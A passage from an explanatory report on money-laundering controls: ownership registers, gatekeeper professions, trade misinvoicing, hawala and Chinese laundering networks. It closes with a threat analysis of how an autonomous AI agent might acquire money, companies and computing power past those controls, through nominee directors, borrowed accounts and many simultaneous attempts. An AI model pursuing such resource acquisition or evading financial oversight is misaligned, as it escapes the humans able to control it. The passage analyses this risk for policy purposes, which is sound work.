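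People with a "legitimate interest" could still ask for access. A 2024 EU directive includes journalists and organizations that work against money laundering in this group, and gives member states until July 2026 to write the new access rules into law. Indicator expected 2026 to be an important year for restoring access, but warned that the changes would not make all the data easy for everyone to get.

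The court's reasoning applies less directly to the United States, because the American register was already closed to the public. Europe has ended up closer to the original American design, in which companies report and only approved users can see the data. One drawback is that a journalist with permission to look up particular companies still can't easily audit the whole database.

But companies in Europe still have to report, and the authorities can still search what they file. If legislators find a lawful way to widen access, the information will already have been collected. In the United States, a later government would have to start collecting it again from millions of companies, and some of those that matter most to investigators may have dissolved by then.

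## Professions that the rules do not cover

The US Treasury defended its exemption for American companies partly by pointing out that banks must still ask these companies who owns them. But a bank's customer may be a professional acting for somebody else. Suppose the contractor sends the city official's $300,000 to her lawyer, who keeps it in an account for clients' money and then buys her a house with it. The lawyer's bank may never learn the official's name. The lawyer is best placed to ask where the money came from, but American AML rules don't require him to.

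If a bank detects 90% of the corrupt officials who open their own accounts but none of those who go through a lawyer, it detects 45% overall when half of the officials use lawyers. If they all use lawyers, it detects none, even though its own checks haven't changed. Real banks do better, because they can question a lawyer about a large payment. But they may also check less carefully when a lawyer is involved. FATF's *Horizontal Review of Gatekeepers’ Technical Compliance Related to Corruption* (2024) warns that a professional's involvement makes a client look more credible, and that the next firm may wrongly assume somebody has already vetted the client.

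An AI agent that hired a lawyer by email could benefit in the same way, because a lawyer who isn't required to identify clients doesn't have to check whether a person is behind the emails.

### What the standard asks of each profession

Since 2003 the FATF has required countries to give gatekeeper professions much the same duties as banks, including extra care with people in prominent public positions and internal controls such as staff training. The duties apply only to certain kinds of work:

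- Lawyers, notaries and accountants have them when they buy or sell property for a client, manage a client's money, or set up and run companies. Defending a client in court doesn't count.
- Estate agents have them when they act for someone buying or selling property.
- Company sellers have them when they form a company or supply a director or nominee shareholder.
- Investment advisers who manage clients' money count as financial institutions, so the standard treats them like banks.

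Four rich countries with similar legal traditions have applied this standard very differently. The scores in the table are from the FATF's review, which estimated how fully each member's laws met selected requirements for the first three groups.

| Country | Who has the duties | Since | Supervisor | FATF score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None of these professions, as a whole | – | None | 0% |
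| Canada | Accountants and estate agents, but not lawyers | 2001 | FINTRAC (law societies oversee lawyers under their own rules) | 65% |
| Australia | Lawyers, accountants, conveyancers and estate agents | July 2026 | AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency | 0%, before the change |
| United Kingdom | Lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company sellers | 2004 | The tax authority and 22 professional bodies | 97% |

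The average score was 74%, and more than half of the FATF's members scored above 80%. But the average counts every member equally, regardless of the size of its economy. The seven members that scored below 50% were Australia, China, the United States, South Korea, Israel, Brazil and Mexico, which together produce 50.9% of the world's GDP. Australia produces less than 2%, so even after its reform, the other six account for almost half.

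Average scores for the four professions ranged only from 73% to 77%, because countries that regulate one of them usually regulate them all. The weakest area was supervisors' powers, at 60%. Company sellers scored lowest on customer due diligence, at 63%, although identifying the owner is the most useful thing a company seller can do.

A country's score may not show which profession its rules leave out. The review lists lawyers and notaries among the professions Canada covers, but CityNews reports that, according to the FATF's 2026 evaluation, the federal law does not cover lawyers.

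### American reforms that stalled

The FATF's 2016 evaluation, *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*, found that anti-money-laundering rules provided minimal coverage of investment advisers, lawyers, accountants, estate agents and most company service providers. In 2024 the United States was still non-compliant with all three FATF Recommendations on these businesses, according to JD Supra.

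Congress came closest to closing the gap with the ENABLERS Act, which would have extended AML duties to gatekeeper professions. The House of Representatives passed it in 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, the same way the Corporate Transparency Act had become law, but Congress dropped it from the final version.

FinCEN then tried to cover some of the same professions by regulation. In August 2024 it issued a rule for investment advisers, but later postponed the start from January 2026 to January 2028. According to *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor*, a Turkish news report, the FATF's 2026 evaluation found that part of the advisory sector still lacked full AML duties despite its high risk.

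The other rule required reports on most transfers of homes to companies or trusts without a loan, anywhere in the country and at any price. FinCEN targeted purchases without a mortgage because a buyer who needs one has to satisfy a lender. It delayed the start of the rule by three months, to 1 March 2026. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 19 March, holding that it exceeded FinCEN's authority, according to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN’s Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide* (2026).

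Another federal court had reached the opposite conclusion. According to Katten's *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule*, that court's judge accepted FinCEN's view, based on its experience with earlier reporting orders, that home purchases of this kind are suspicious as a category. The Texas judge thought FinCEN was trying to regulate an immense number of transactions without showing that they were inherently suspicious. As with banks' alarms, most reports under so broad a rule would concern innocent people, who often buy homes through a company or trust for privacy or to plan an inheritance.

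FinCEN has confirmed that nobody has to report while the Texas order remains in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*. The official can therefore buy a house through a company without any lender, estate agent or lawyer having a duty to ask about the money.

The United States was rated effective in most respects even though its rules leave out whole professions. The evaluation published on 1 December 2026 rated it high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and found it at least largely compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). However, the FATF put the country in enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to correct its main deficiencies, including these gaps.

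International pressure has worked elsewhere. Iceland, South Africa and Türkiye all had to improve their supervision of gatekeepers under plans they agreed while on the grey list, and all three scored at least 95% in the 2024 review. The United States is less vulnerable to this pressure because banks in other countries can't easily avoid doing business in dollars.

### Australia's extension and Britain's new supervisor

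Australia extended its anti-money-laundering law to the professions it had left out on 1 July 2026, 23 years after the FATF first asked for it. In *Enrol now and meet your obligations*, AUSTRAC gave them until 29 July to enrol. AUSTRAC expected about 80,000 businesses to come under the law for the first time, according to Legl's *The clock is ticking*. It is too soon to know whether these businesses now turn away more criminals.

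Much will depend on how often AUSTRAC inspects its new businesses. British supervisors reviewed about 8% of the firms they oversee in 2024–25, according to government figures cited in Moody's *When the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) comes to the UK*. Those figures also include financial firms. At that rate, a firm would wait about 12 years between reviews on average. To match the British rate, AUSTRAC would have to review 6,400 of its new businesses a year.

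British supervisors class about 9% of firms as high-risk, so they could review nearly all of those every year if they reviewed no others. But a careful criminal would then look for a lawyer with a routine practice and a clean record, whose firm would be unlikely to be reviewed.

The British government has decided that its AML system has too many supervisors. In October 2025 it chose the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the main financial regulator, as the sole AML supervisor of legal, accountancy and company services. At the time, 22 professional bodies and three public agencies shared supervision of the wider system, according to A&O Shearman's *HMT confirms UK FCA to be sole AML supervisor for professional services* (2025). The government's 2022 review had suggested that weaknesses in supervision might need structural change, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s AML/CTF Supervisory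 Reform*. The FCA should take over by 2029, according to Today's Conveyancer's *Treasury publishes response to consultation on transferring AML supervision to FCA*.

A single regulator should find it easier to compare firms across professions, and it has no members to protect. But the Law Society, which represents solicitors, warns that nobody can supervise lawyers' AML work properly without understanding legal practice, according to VinciWorks' *Treasury confirms plans to hand AML supervision to the FCA*. The FCA can hire people who understand it, so this is a weak reason to leave supervision to the profession. The FATF is due to evaluate the United Kingdom in 2027, so it will probably rate the old arrangement.

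### Evidence that criminals use the gaps

It is hard to measure how often criminals use professionals who have no AML duties, partly because those professionals file no reports. The best-known test is an undercover investigation that Global Witness published in 2016. Its investigator visited 13 New York law firms and posed as an adviser to an African government minister who wanted to bring suspicious money into the United States. Lawyers at all but one suggested ways to do it, such as using companies that would hide the minister's name.

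These were first meetings, and none of the lawyers took the minister on as a client. Some might have refused after checking who he was. The thirteen firms were also not a random sample of American lawyers, because all of them had been willing to meet a stranger. But the investigator got useful advice even though he made the minister sound corrupt, so someone with a less suspicious story would presumably have found it easier.

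The FATF's review cites a study of 150 cases of grand corruption, 128 of which (85%) involved shell companies. The figure doesn't show whether the people who formed those companies were lawyers, knew about the crimes or worked in countries whose rules didn't cover their profession. Mossack Fonseca couldn't name most of the owners of the companies it set up, even though it had legal duties to check its clients.

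Criminal cases show that some lawyers take part in financial crime. The FATF's examples include lawyers who hid embezzled money in shell companies, arranged kickbacks on a sale of government debt, and concealed fraud using the accounts they held for clients. The FATF stresses that most professionals are honest but gives no estimate of how many are not.

### The argument from confidentiality

Lawyers object to these duties mainly because clients need to be able to speak freely. Someone who wonders whether a payment would be a bribe should be able to ask a lawyer before she makes it. She may not ask if the lawyer might report her, and the ban on warning clients means he could never tell her that he had. On this view, reporting duties turn lawyers into informers, and people commit crimes that good advice would have prevented.

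Canada's Supreme Court accepted part of this argument in 2015. It struck down parts of the federal law as they applied to lawyers, largely because officials could search law offices without enough protection for confidential material. The law still does not cover Canadian lawyers.

The FATF replies that most of its members have imposed the duties on lawyers without encroaching on legal privilege, the rule that protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. Its standard exempts privileged information from reporting, and the duties don't apply to litigation. A lawyer who holds a client's $300,000 and buys a house with it is also doing work that a bank or an estate agent could do, and the client shouldn't get more secrecy just because a lawyer does it.

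This reply shows that a country can write such a law. It is weaker evidence that clients still confide in their lawyers, because the number of countries with the law doesn't measure what clients no longer tell them. But the objection is much stronger against requiring lawyers to report clients than against requiring them to identify clients. A copy of a client's passport in the lawyer's files reveals nothing about the advice the client asked for, and police might need it years later.

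Canada has a similar compromise. Its law societies have their own AML rules, but lawyers don't have to report suspicions. The FATF's evaluators found "uneven coverage, sectoral gaps and limited supervisory intensity", CityNews reports. According to The Tribune, the lack of reports also leaves FINTRAC with little information about some higher-risk dealings. Better supervision could fix the uneven coverage, but not the lack of reports, which results from the exemption.

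### Whether coverage changes behaviour

Professions that do have to report often report very little. Canadian businesses outside finance file far fewer reports than expected given their exposure to risk, according to The Tribune, though accountants and estate agents have had to report since 2001. Lawyers in the United Kingdom have had to report since 2004, but they file less than 1% of the country's reports.

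Lawyers may file few reports for innocent reasons. Banks process vastly more payments than lawyers do, and legal privilege rules out some reports. A lawyer may also turn a suspicious client away at the first meeting. Banks' very high number of reports is poor evidence that their controls work, so a low number doesn't prove that lawyers' controls fail.

The FATF's ratings are somewhat better evidence. All five members evaluated in the new round by May 2026 had scored at least 88% for their laws on gatekeepers in the 2024 review, but only Singapore was rated effective on non-financial businesses. That rating also covers casinos and jewellers, so lawyers and estate agents may not account for all of the shortfall.

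In the email experiments, company sellers in Britain did badly even though the law had covered their trade for years. Sellers in offshore centres, whose governments had been under much heavier pressure to enforce the rules, did better. Professions seem to often ignore the duty unless somebody enforces it. If that is right, Australia's law will achieve little until AUSTRAC starts penalising firms, and the American gap would take years to close even if Congress passed a new ENABLERS Act now.

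## Moving value through trade and informal banking

Legislators in some countries chose to leave lawyers and estate agents outside the rules. Trade and informal banking are harder to cover, because value can cross a border without a matching bank transfer. The city official could export goods invoiced at less than their value. She could also hand cash to a broker at home whose partner abroad pays out the same amount. Even perfect bank checks on every transfer leaving the country would miss both methods.

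*Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026) argues that much laundering moves through trade and informal banking, and that AML controls, built mainly for the formal financial sector, are poor at detecting it there. The article is a book review and offers no measurements. Estimates of trade-based laundering are poor. The evidence on Chinese underground banking is better, and it suggests that informal channels often pass through ordinary banks.

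### One misstated invoice

Suppose the official's company buys machine parts for $400,000, using the $300,000 bribe and $100,000 of honest income. It exports them to a foreign company that she also controls and invoices it for only $100,000. The foreign company pays the invoice and resells the parts for $400,000. She now has $300,000 abroad, although the only money that crossed the border was the $100,000 payment into her own country.

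*Trade-based money laundering* uses the sale of goods to move criminal money or disguise its origin. Launderers can misstate the quantity or type of goods. The US Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* describes smugglers who bring stolen Mexican crude oil into the United States labelled as "waste oil".

A customs officer can see the parts and their declared value but not who paid for them. The bank sees a $100,000 payment but may not see the invoice, because banks usually handle shipping documents only when they finance a sale. If the bank does ask for the invoice, it will match the payment. To spot the problem, someone would have to know that the parts are worth $400,000 and that the buyer and seller have the same owner. A bank that handled both the purchase and the sale might notice that her company had lost three-quarters of its money, but she could use two banks,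 and honest companies sometimes lose that much on a bad deal too.

Customs services also have little reason to check whether exports are underpriced, since underpricing usually doesn't reduce the duty the government collects. They care more about imports, but according to the US Treasury, American customs relies on importers' own statements of value and tariff rate to collect duties. Prosecutors have charged an Indonesian jewellery company with evading more than $86 million in duties on $1.2 billion of imports, partly by claiming that jewellery made in Indonesia came from Jordan.

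Customs officers generally examine only a few per cent of shipments physically, and they choose them mainly by risk. If they opened a random 2%, a trader who sent ten shipments would have an 82% chance of having none opened. Opening more containers would help officers catch drugs, but would help much less with false prices. An officer who opened the official's container would find the machine parts listed in the documents. She would then have to work out what they were worth, which is easy for copper but hard for specialised or second-hand machinery.

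### Comparing two countries' records

Because inspections reveal so little about prices, researchers try to use national statistics to estimate *misinvoicing*, the deliberate misstatement of trade. Every export should appear as an import in another country's statistics. If one country records $100 million of phone exports to a neighbour and the neighbour records $130 million of phone imports from it, someone may have understated the exports by $30 million.

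This method detects only traders who give the two countries different information. It would miss the official, because both customs services receive the same false invoice for $100,000 and their records agree.

Comparing two countries' trade records can also show gaps when nobody has lied. For example, a mining country might ship $10 million of copper to a trading hub, which sells it to a manufacturer in a third country. The mining country may record an export to the hub, while the third country records an import from the mining country. A researcher who compares the records one pair of countries at a time will find $10 million of exports to the hub with no matching import, and $10 million of imports from the mining country with no matching export.

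Import figures usually include freight and insurance, and export figures usually don't, so researchers deduct a standard percentage from the import figures. If they assume that freight and insurance add 10% to the value of the goods when they really add 6%, honestly reported exports of $1 billion will produce a false gap of about $36 million. False gaps can also appear when goods shipped in December count towards different years in the two countries, or when customs officers put the same product in different categories.

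Global Financial Integrity, a research group in Washington, made these comparisons famous with estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars a year for developing countries. One objection is that such totals add up the gaps in one direction without subtracting those in the other, which makes random errors look like crime. Suppose 100 trade routes have no misinvoicing, and recording errors produce a gap of plus $1 million on half of them and minus $1 million on the rest. The net gap is zero, but counting only the positive gaps gives $50 million.

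If the gaps are real misinvoicing, researchers shouldn't subtract money smuggled into a country from money smuggled out, because one doesn't compensate for the other. This is the usual defence, but it assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the gaps are real misinvoicing.

Even a perfect estimate of misinvoicing would not measure laundering, because an importer might understate a price to save duty, and an exporter might do it to keep honestly earned money out of reach of currency controls. The national and global totals are therefore too unreliable to add to estimates of criminal money. Comparing export and import records is more useful for deciding what to investigate. If the declared import value of phones from one country is always a third lower than their declared export value, customs can ask the importers to explain.

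### Hawala and debts that cancel

Informal banking can move value without goods or false invoices. The best-known form is *hawala*, a network of brokers who pay out money on one another's behalf. Suppose a nurse in London wants to send $1,000 to her mother in Nairobi. She gives the money to a London broker, who asks a Nairobi broker to pay her mother from his own cash. The London broker now owes the Nairobi broker $1,000.

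The next day, a Nairobi shopkeeper needs to pay $1,000 to a supplier in London. He pays the Nairobi broker, and the London broker pays the supplier. The brokers' debts cancel out. Two people have each sent $1,000 between Britain and Kenya, but no money has crossed a border.

Most customers have good reasons to use hawala. It can be quick and cheap, and it reaches places with few banks. Some customers have no alternative, like the Somali refugee whose bank refused to transfer money to his family. In the United States, a broker can operate legally by registering as a money services business and following AML rules. FinCEN (2025) asked banks to look out for Chinese laundering networks. It pointed them to one box on the reporting form for suspicious use of informal value transfer and another for unlicensed or unregistered businesses.

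Hawala works best when money flows both ways. If the shopkeeper had needed to send only $800, the London broker would still owe $200. If most customers in London send money and few in Nairobi do, the debt keeps growing until the brokers settle it with cash, goods or a bank transfer. A bank would learn very little about individual customers from one transfer that combined hundreds of their payments, but it could question the transfer itself. A broker who wants to avoid such a transfer needs customers who want to move money in the opposite direction.

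### Why drug cash meets Chinese savings

Chinese underground bankers have found many such customers. China limits its citizens to transferring $50,000 abroad a year, so someone in Shanghai who wants a $500,000 house in California would need ten years' allowance. Drug traffickers in the United States, by contrast, have plenty of dollars in cash and want spendable money in Mexico.

Suppose a broker collects $100,000 of drug cash in Los Angeles. His partner in Mexico immediately gives the cartel pesos worth nearly that much. The broker sells the dollars to the house buyer, who pays him in renminbi inside China. These are called *mirror transactions*, because separate payments in different countries balance one another. The cartel and the house buyer don't need to know about each other. The broker ends up with renminbi in China and fewer pesos in Mexico. He can reduce this mismatch by sending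 Chinese goods to Mexico for sale, which is why informal banking and trade are often used together.

The house buyer may have earned his money honestly and be breaking only China's currency rules. But his demand for dollars gives the broker a use for drug cash, and such deals make honest savings and criminal proceeds hard to separate.

The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (2026) traces the networks' growth to China's limit on currency exchange and to Mexico's 2010 restrictions on dollar deposits, which made it harder for cartels to bring their cash home. Both restrictions seem to have worked well enough to create demand for a way around them. The report also notes that American officials' use of the word "Chinese" for these networks does not appear to imply any link to China's government.

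### Why the fees are so low

Chinese networks appear to charge criminals very little. An American indictment quoted in Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Issues Advisory Highlighting Nexus Between Chinese Money Laundering Networks and Mexico-Based Cartels* alleges that they take 0.5% to 2%, compared with 5% to 10% or more for older methods. These figures are a prosecutor's allegation, not a survey of prices, but they are consistent with Nazzari and Reuter's view that there is no sign of laundering becoming more expensive. The US Treasury also says that these brokers charge less than other launderers.

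The US Treasury says the brokers charge their Chinese customers high fees, so the low fee for cartels doesn't show that the work is almost risk-free. Suppose a broker takes 1% from the cartel and 5% from the house buyer. On $100,000, he pays the cartel $99,000 and receives renminbi worth $105,000 from the buyer. His margin is $6,000, of which $5,000 comes from the buyer.

Some networks have also guaranteed to cover their criminal clients' losses if thieves or police take the cash. In this example, the broker could lose almost 6% of the cash he collected and still break even, before other costs. The cartel would still pay only its 1% fee. So police could seize a larger share of the money than that fee suggests, and the cartel might be barely affected.

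### What the bank reports contain

FinCEN's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, published in August 2025, is the largest collection of evidence on these networks. It covers 137,153 reports that banks and other firms filed from 2020 to 2024, describing about $312 billion in suspicious activity. The table shows some of the groups within that total, and these groups can overlap.

| Reports that mention | Number | Reported value | Average per report |
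|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the dataset | 137,153 | $312 billion | $2.3 million |
| Cash deposits | 46,360 | over $33 billion | $0.7 million |
| People described as Chinese students | 20,282 | $13.8 billion | $0.7 million |
| Property | 17,389 | over $53.7 billion | $3.1 million |
| Trade-based money laundering by name | 512 | $9.7 billion | $19 million |

Like the $2 trillion in the FinCEN Files, the $312 billion is the total that banks reported as suspicious, not an estimate of money laundered. Reports can include attempted payments, lawful ones and the same money moving through several accounts. If $100,000 enters one account, moves to a second and then leaves the country, banks may report $300,000 of suspicious activity. Reports can also update earlier reports or describe payments from before 2020. But the total leaves out whatever banks didn't notice and cash that never reached a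 bank. The median report was for about $86,000, so a small number of very large reports account for much of the total.

FinCEN also searched for people with Chinese passports and for words that might indicate a laundering network. That is partly why Chinese nationals feature so prominently in the results, and the data can't be used to estimate how much laundering other nationalities do. Some of the people reported are probably innocent. A student whose parents send money for tuition and rent can look much like one who lends her account to a launderer, and tuition was among the explanations customers gave most often.

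Banks named trade-based laundering in only 0.4% of the reports, though FinCEN found signs of it in others. In the largest scheme FinCEN describes, electronics companies and thousands of Chinese nationals bought electronics and gift cards in bulk. One firm reported more than seven million card charges, worth over $6 billion, between 2019 and 2024. The average charge was under $900, so a single phone purchase looks like ordinary shopping. A bank can see the pattern only by adding up the purchases and checking who pays off the cards.

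Newer evidence suggests that the networks have kept growing, or at least adapting. In March 2026 the US Treasury called them the dominant professional launderers for drug traffickers and other international criminal groups. They increasingly handle the proceeds of fraud and are exchanging more dollars for *stablecoins*, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. They do this partly to avoid large transfers between bank accounts inside China, which might attract the authorities' attention.

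Banks can find more of this activity when someone tells them what to look for. FinCEN received over 500 reports that used the key term from its 2025 advisory, covering about $7.1 billion, according to its *Treasury Convenes Financial Institutions and Law Enforcement*. Some of the transactions dated from December 2018, so banks recognized them late, though they may have reported some of them earlier.

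In October 2026 American regulators fined Bank of America more than $1.2 billion for failing to properly report over $5 billion in suspicious transactions, according to The Straits Times' *US fines Bank of America US$1.2b for anti-money laundering violations*. More than $1 billion of that involved the regulators' highest-priority risks, which included Chinese laundering networks and possible trade-based laundering, according to Mundo Now's *Bank of America Fine Tops $1.21 Billion Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). The warning signs included large transfers to China with vague descriptions such as "for goods".

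### Cash, people and trust

Informal banking can still be detected. The networks may avoid an international transfer, but they usually have to get American cash into American accounts, which is why banks filed 85% of the reports in FinCEN's dataset. They also need couriers to collect the money and people to open accounts, any of whom can steal from the network, make a mistake or cooperate with police.

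Prosecutors have used these weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service describes a case against 24 people accused of trafficking drugs and laundering money for the Sinaloa cartel, in which more than $50 million in drug proceeds reportedly changed hands. Members of another network pleaded guilty to laundering over $92 million. Da Ying Sze, the TD Bank customer, admitted coordinating a $653 million conspiracy. Zhi Dong Zhang faces charges in two states. Prosecutors allege he used more than 100 shell companies in one scheme and 150 companies with 170 bank accounts in the other. The second scheme allegedly laundered about $20 million, or less than $120,000 per account, and running that many accounts takes a lot of work and leaves many records.

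Reporting people doesn't always stop them. FinCEN describes one person who was reported 87 times between 2010 and 2024, nearly always by casinos. Twelve institutions reported another person 34 times, for over $81 million in suspicious activity. FinCEN doesn't say what happened to their accounts, and police may have been watching them. But the US Treasury reports that some couriers run dozens of accounts under false identities and may not even try to avoid being reported or having accounts closed, and they seem to treat closures as routine.

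An AI agent exchanging digital money through such a network would depend on the same couriers, because much of the broker's supply of dollars starts as banknotes that someone has to collect. It would also have to trust a broker it couldn't sue. Family and community ties help many human customers do this, but a customer who doesn't know the launderer can sometimes rely on an intermediary instead. Mondaq's *FinCEN Sounds The Alarm On Digital Asset Investment Scam Centers* describes "guarantee marketplaces", networks of Chinese-language chat groups that act as trusted intermediaries between buyers and sellers of laundering and other criminal services.

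Governments can also act against these intermediaries. In June 2025 FinCEN used a new law against three Mexican financial institutions that it accused of helping cartels, and all three eventually closed. That October it cut off Huione Group from the American financial system, saying the Cambodian company had laundered at least $4 billion. By June 2026 FinCEN was proposing to extend the ban to Huione's successors, saying they were trying to get around the original one.

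## Where AI agents might meet weaker controls than launderers do

Money-laundering controls so often fail against people like the city official that it is tempting to conclude they would fail against AI agents too. The argument can be set out in numbered premises:

1. Financial controls fail to stop most criminal money.
2. An AI agent determined to acquire money, companies and computing power would face the same controls.
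3. The agent would be at least as good at getting past them as a launderer is.
4. So financial controls can't reliably keep those resources away from the agent.

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) comes closest to making this argument. LoPucki, an American law professor, worried about companies that software controls with no human above it. He started from the law professor Shawn Bayern's claim that anyone can create such a company under existing law by putting an algorithm in charge. He used results from the first round of email experiments with company sellers to argue that software would find a willing seller as easily as criminals do. He also reported that Delaware had kept a corporation in good standing although it had no directors.

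Bayern thought legislatures could easily change the law if they disliked the result. LoPucki disagreed, because states and countries compete to register companies, and a company can leave a state that becomes strict. In six of the eight jurisdictions he surveyed, companies had at least one legal way to move in and one to move out. Later events partly support both views. LoPucki cited an estimate that a forerunner of the Corporate Transparency Act had a 1% chance of passing. Congress enacted the Act in 2021, but the Treasury later exempted every American company from it.

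### Unseized money and unchecked customers

"Fail to stop" can mean that authorities don't seize criminal money, or that firms don't refuse criminal customers. LoPucki relied on evidence about refusal. The interception rate measures only seizure, so it can be very low even if banks refuse nearly everyone they should.

Suppose 1,000 drug dealers each make $100,000 in cash. Banks refuse to open accounts for 900 of them, who live on the cash instead, and police seize $2 million of the $100 million total. The interception rate is 2%, even though the banks turned away 90% of the dealers. An AI agent that was turned away would be much worse off than these dealers, because it could do little with cash. Low seizure rates are therefore weak evidence about how well these controls would stop AI agents.

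The argument works better if its first premise is that a persistent customer can usually find a firm that will serve it without proper checks. The evidence for this premise is good for company sellers but weaker for banks. LoPucki describes an early test in which Sharman wrote to 54 company sellers in 22 countries. Seventeen offered him a company without independent proof of his identity, but only two of those would also supply an anonymous bank account. The sample was tiny and the results date from 2011, but they suggest that an anonymous account is much harder to get than an anonymous company. The later experiment with banks doesn't settle the matter, because it didn't measure how hard it is to pass their standard check.

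### Income with no crime behind it

The city official needs to launder her $300,000 because she can't explain where it came from. Suppose an AI agent earns the same amount by building websites for small businesses, through a company with a human director. The customers pay invoices for websites they received, so there is no predicate offence and nothing to launder. A bank that compares the payments with what it knows about the company will find that they fit, because the company described its business truthfully. The agent also avoids a launderer's fee, which would be $24,000 for the official at the median rate in American court cases.

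Suspicious-activity reports, prosecution and confiscation all normally depend on a suspected crime. An AI agent that earned its money honestly might therefore never trigger three of the four functions: detection, punishment and recovery. In this respect, it would face fewer controls than a launderer.

LoPucki also assumed that independent software would need an income, and listed proposals for software-run businesses in data storage, bike rental and vending machines. But he expected such companies to do best in crime, where being hard to catch is most useful. If he is right, the agent would have to hide its money after all, as the official does. An agent that could earn good money legally would have an obvious reason to avoid crime, though, because it wouldn't need to hide the money. Both views are predictions about which businesses would be profitable for software.

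Even if the agent's income is lawful, banks must identify every customer, so the website company still has to name its owner. If the agent lied about the owner to get the account, the lie may itself be a crime. But if a woman really owns all the shares and lets the agent make the decisions, the form that names her is correct, and the bank has no false statement to discover.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security problems with AI agents that buy and sell, points out that identification rules assume a human account holder. If an agent controls an account and transacts by itself, it is unclear who the customer is. The rule that a beneficial owner must be a natural person leaves the same gap, because the rules don't tell banks to ask whether any human controls a company.

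Legislators could close the legal part of this gap. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025), a paper on using AI agents to do banks' compliance work, counts rules on terrorist financing and sanctions as part of AML. A person can break those rules with honestly earned money, because they depend on who owns the money or what it is for. A country could make it an offence to run an account for an AI agent, then add that offence to the list of crimes whose proceeds count as laundered. Existing law might also apply to some agents. According to *SoK*, an agent that makes large-scale financial transactions could count as an unregistered money services business.

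Applying sanctions to an AI agent is harder in practice, because sanctions checks work largely by comparing names with a list, and the agent's name would not be on the company's papers. A bank would have to notice that software was making the decisions behind ordinary invoices.

An agent might also use an account that somebody else has already opened. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes commercial products that let agents make purchases for consumers through existing payment networks and bank accounts. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, classified more than 1,000 public software tools that connect AI systems to financial services. It found that between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let the AI carry out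 transactions as well as read data. The institute did not check whether the tools worked as advertised.

A launderer has to bribe, trick or recruit somebody to get access to a clean account, while software companies are offering agents that access as a convenience. This is probably the best-documented difference in the agent's favour. But the account's owner can read the statements and cancel the access, so the agent can use the money but may lose access to it. The advantage matters most when the owner has stopped paying attention or is happy to let the agent keep what it earns.

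### Whether threats work on software

LoPucki describes software-run companies as "harder to catch and impossible to punish". An official may refuse a bribe because she fears prison and disgrace, but software can't go to prison. Losing this deterrent could matter a great deal, even if the chance of being caught stays the same.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the official has a 2% chance of losing her $300,000 and a 5% chance of going to prison, and that she would pay $2 million to avoid prison. Her expected loss is $6,000 from confiscation and $100,000 from prison. An agent that faced the same odds but cared only about the money would expect to lose $6,000, so the deterrent would be about 94% smaller.

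*How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on the legal identity of AI agents, makes a good case that confiscation could deter software even though prison can't. It argues that any agent with goals needs resources, including the computing power it runs on, so whoever controls those resources has leverage over what the agent does. Confiscation might even deter software more than it deters people, since a person who loses all her money can still look for a job.

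But this leverage works only if someone can find the resources. The article proposes a new kind of company through which AI agents would hold property openly, which would make the threat to take it credible. If an agent instead hides its money behind a nominee and has only a 2% chance of losing it, the threat is small. The reply is therefore a better argument for building controls around AI agents' resources than for trusting the controls banks have now.

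The agent's human helpers can still go to prison, and this may be the more useful threat today. LoPucki cites a World Bank study in which investigators reported that front men usually give up, confess and cooperate once police come after them. An agent that needs a human director is therefore exposed to that person's fear of prison, even if the threat of prison does not deter the agent itself. But police need a reason to visit the director, and a website company that looks honest may never give them one. The director may also not know that the client is software, in which case even a full confession would not reveal it.

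LoPucki's claim and the reply to it are both based on reasoning about what goal-directed software would do, not on observations of how AI agents respond to penalties. Some agents might avoid breaking the law because their developers trained them to, even without the threat of a penalty.

### Many attempts at once

At the success rate in the email experiments, a buyer who writes to 33 company sellers has about a 95% chance that at least one will offer a company without requiring identification. An AI agent could write to 1,000, and several copies could share the work, but the extra attempts would add little because the controls are already so weak.

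Extra attempts matter much more against good controls. Suppose that reforms cut the success rate per approach from 8.7% to 0.3%. A person who made 33 approaches would then have about a 9% chance of succeeding at least once, but an agent that made 1,000 would still have a 95% chance. To limit the agent to a 10% chance, the success rate would have to fall to about one in 9,500. So a control that is strict enough for people can be inadequate for software, even if it treats each application the same way.

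This calculation assumes that failed attempts cost nothing, and that assumption is doubtful. A thousand similar enquiries are easier to notice than 33. Suppose each approach has a probability *s* of success and a probability *a* of alerting somebody who can block all further attempts. If the agent makes its approaches one after another, the chance that it succeeds before anyone blocks it is

s / (s + a)

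The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so the agent can't improve its odds by being more patient. With a 1% chance of an alarm on each attempt, it would succeed before raising an alarm 90% of the time if *s* is 8.7%, but only 23% of the time if *s* is 0.3%. It could do better by making all its attempts at once, before any warning spreads, though firms might then close the accounts it had just opened.

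Volume is therefore a large advantage against firms that don't share information and a much smaller one against firms that do. FATF's *Horizon Scan* (2025), a paper on criminal uses of AI, lists some of the signs that financial intelligence units look for, including coordinated activity and different customers using the same device. These signs would help against an agent that ran many accounts in one country's banks, but less against one that used company sellers around the world, because a careless seller has little reason to warn anybody. Somebody must also act on the warnings, and FinCEN's data included a person whom firms had reported 87 times.

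Large-scale laundering by AI agents is still mostly conjecture. The FATF lists fully automated laundering among potential risks and writes that criminals "could" deploy agents on a scale that overwhelms banks' systems. It says several of its scenarios draw on real cases but does not specify which parts have happened. In all the scenarios, a human criminal runs the agents and keeps the money.

### Generated faces and documents

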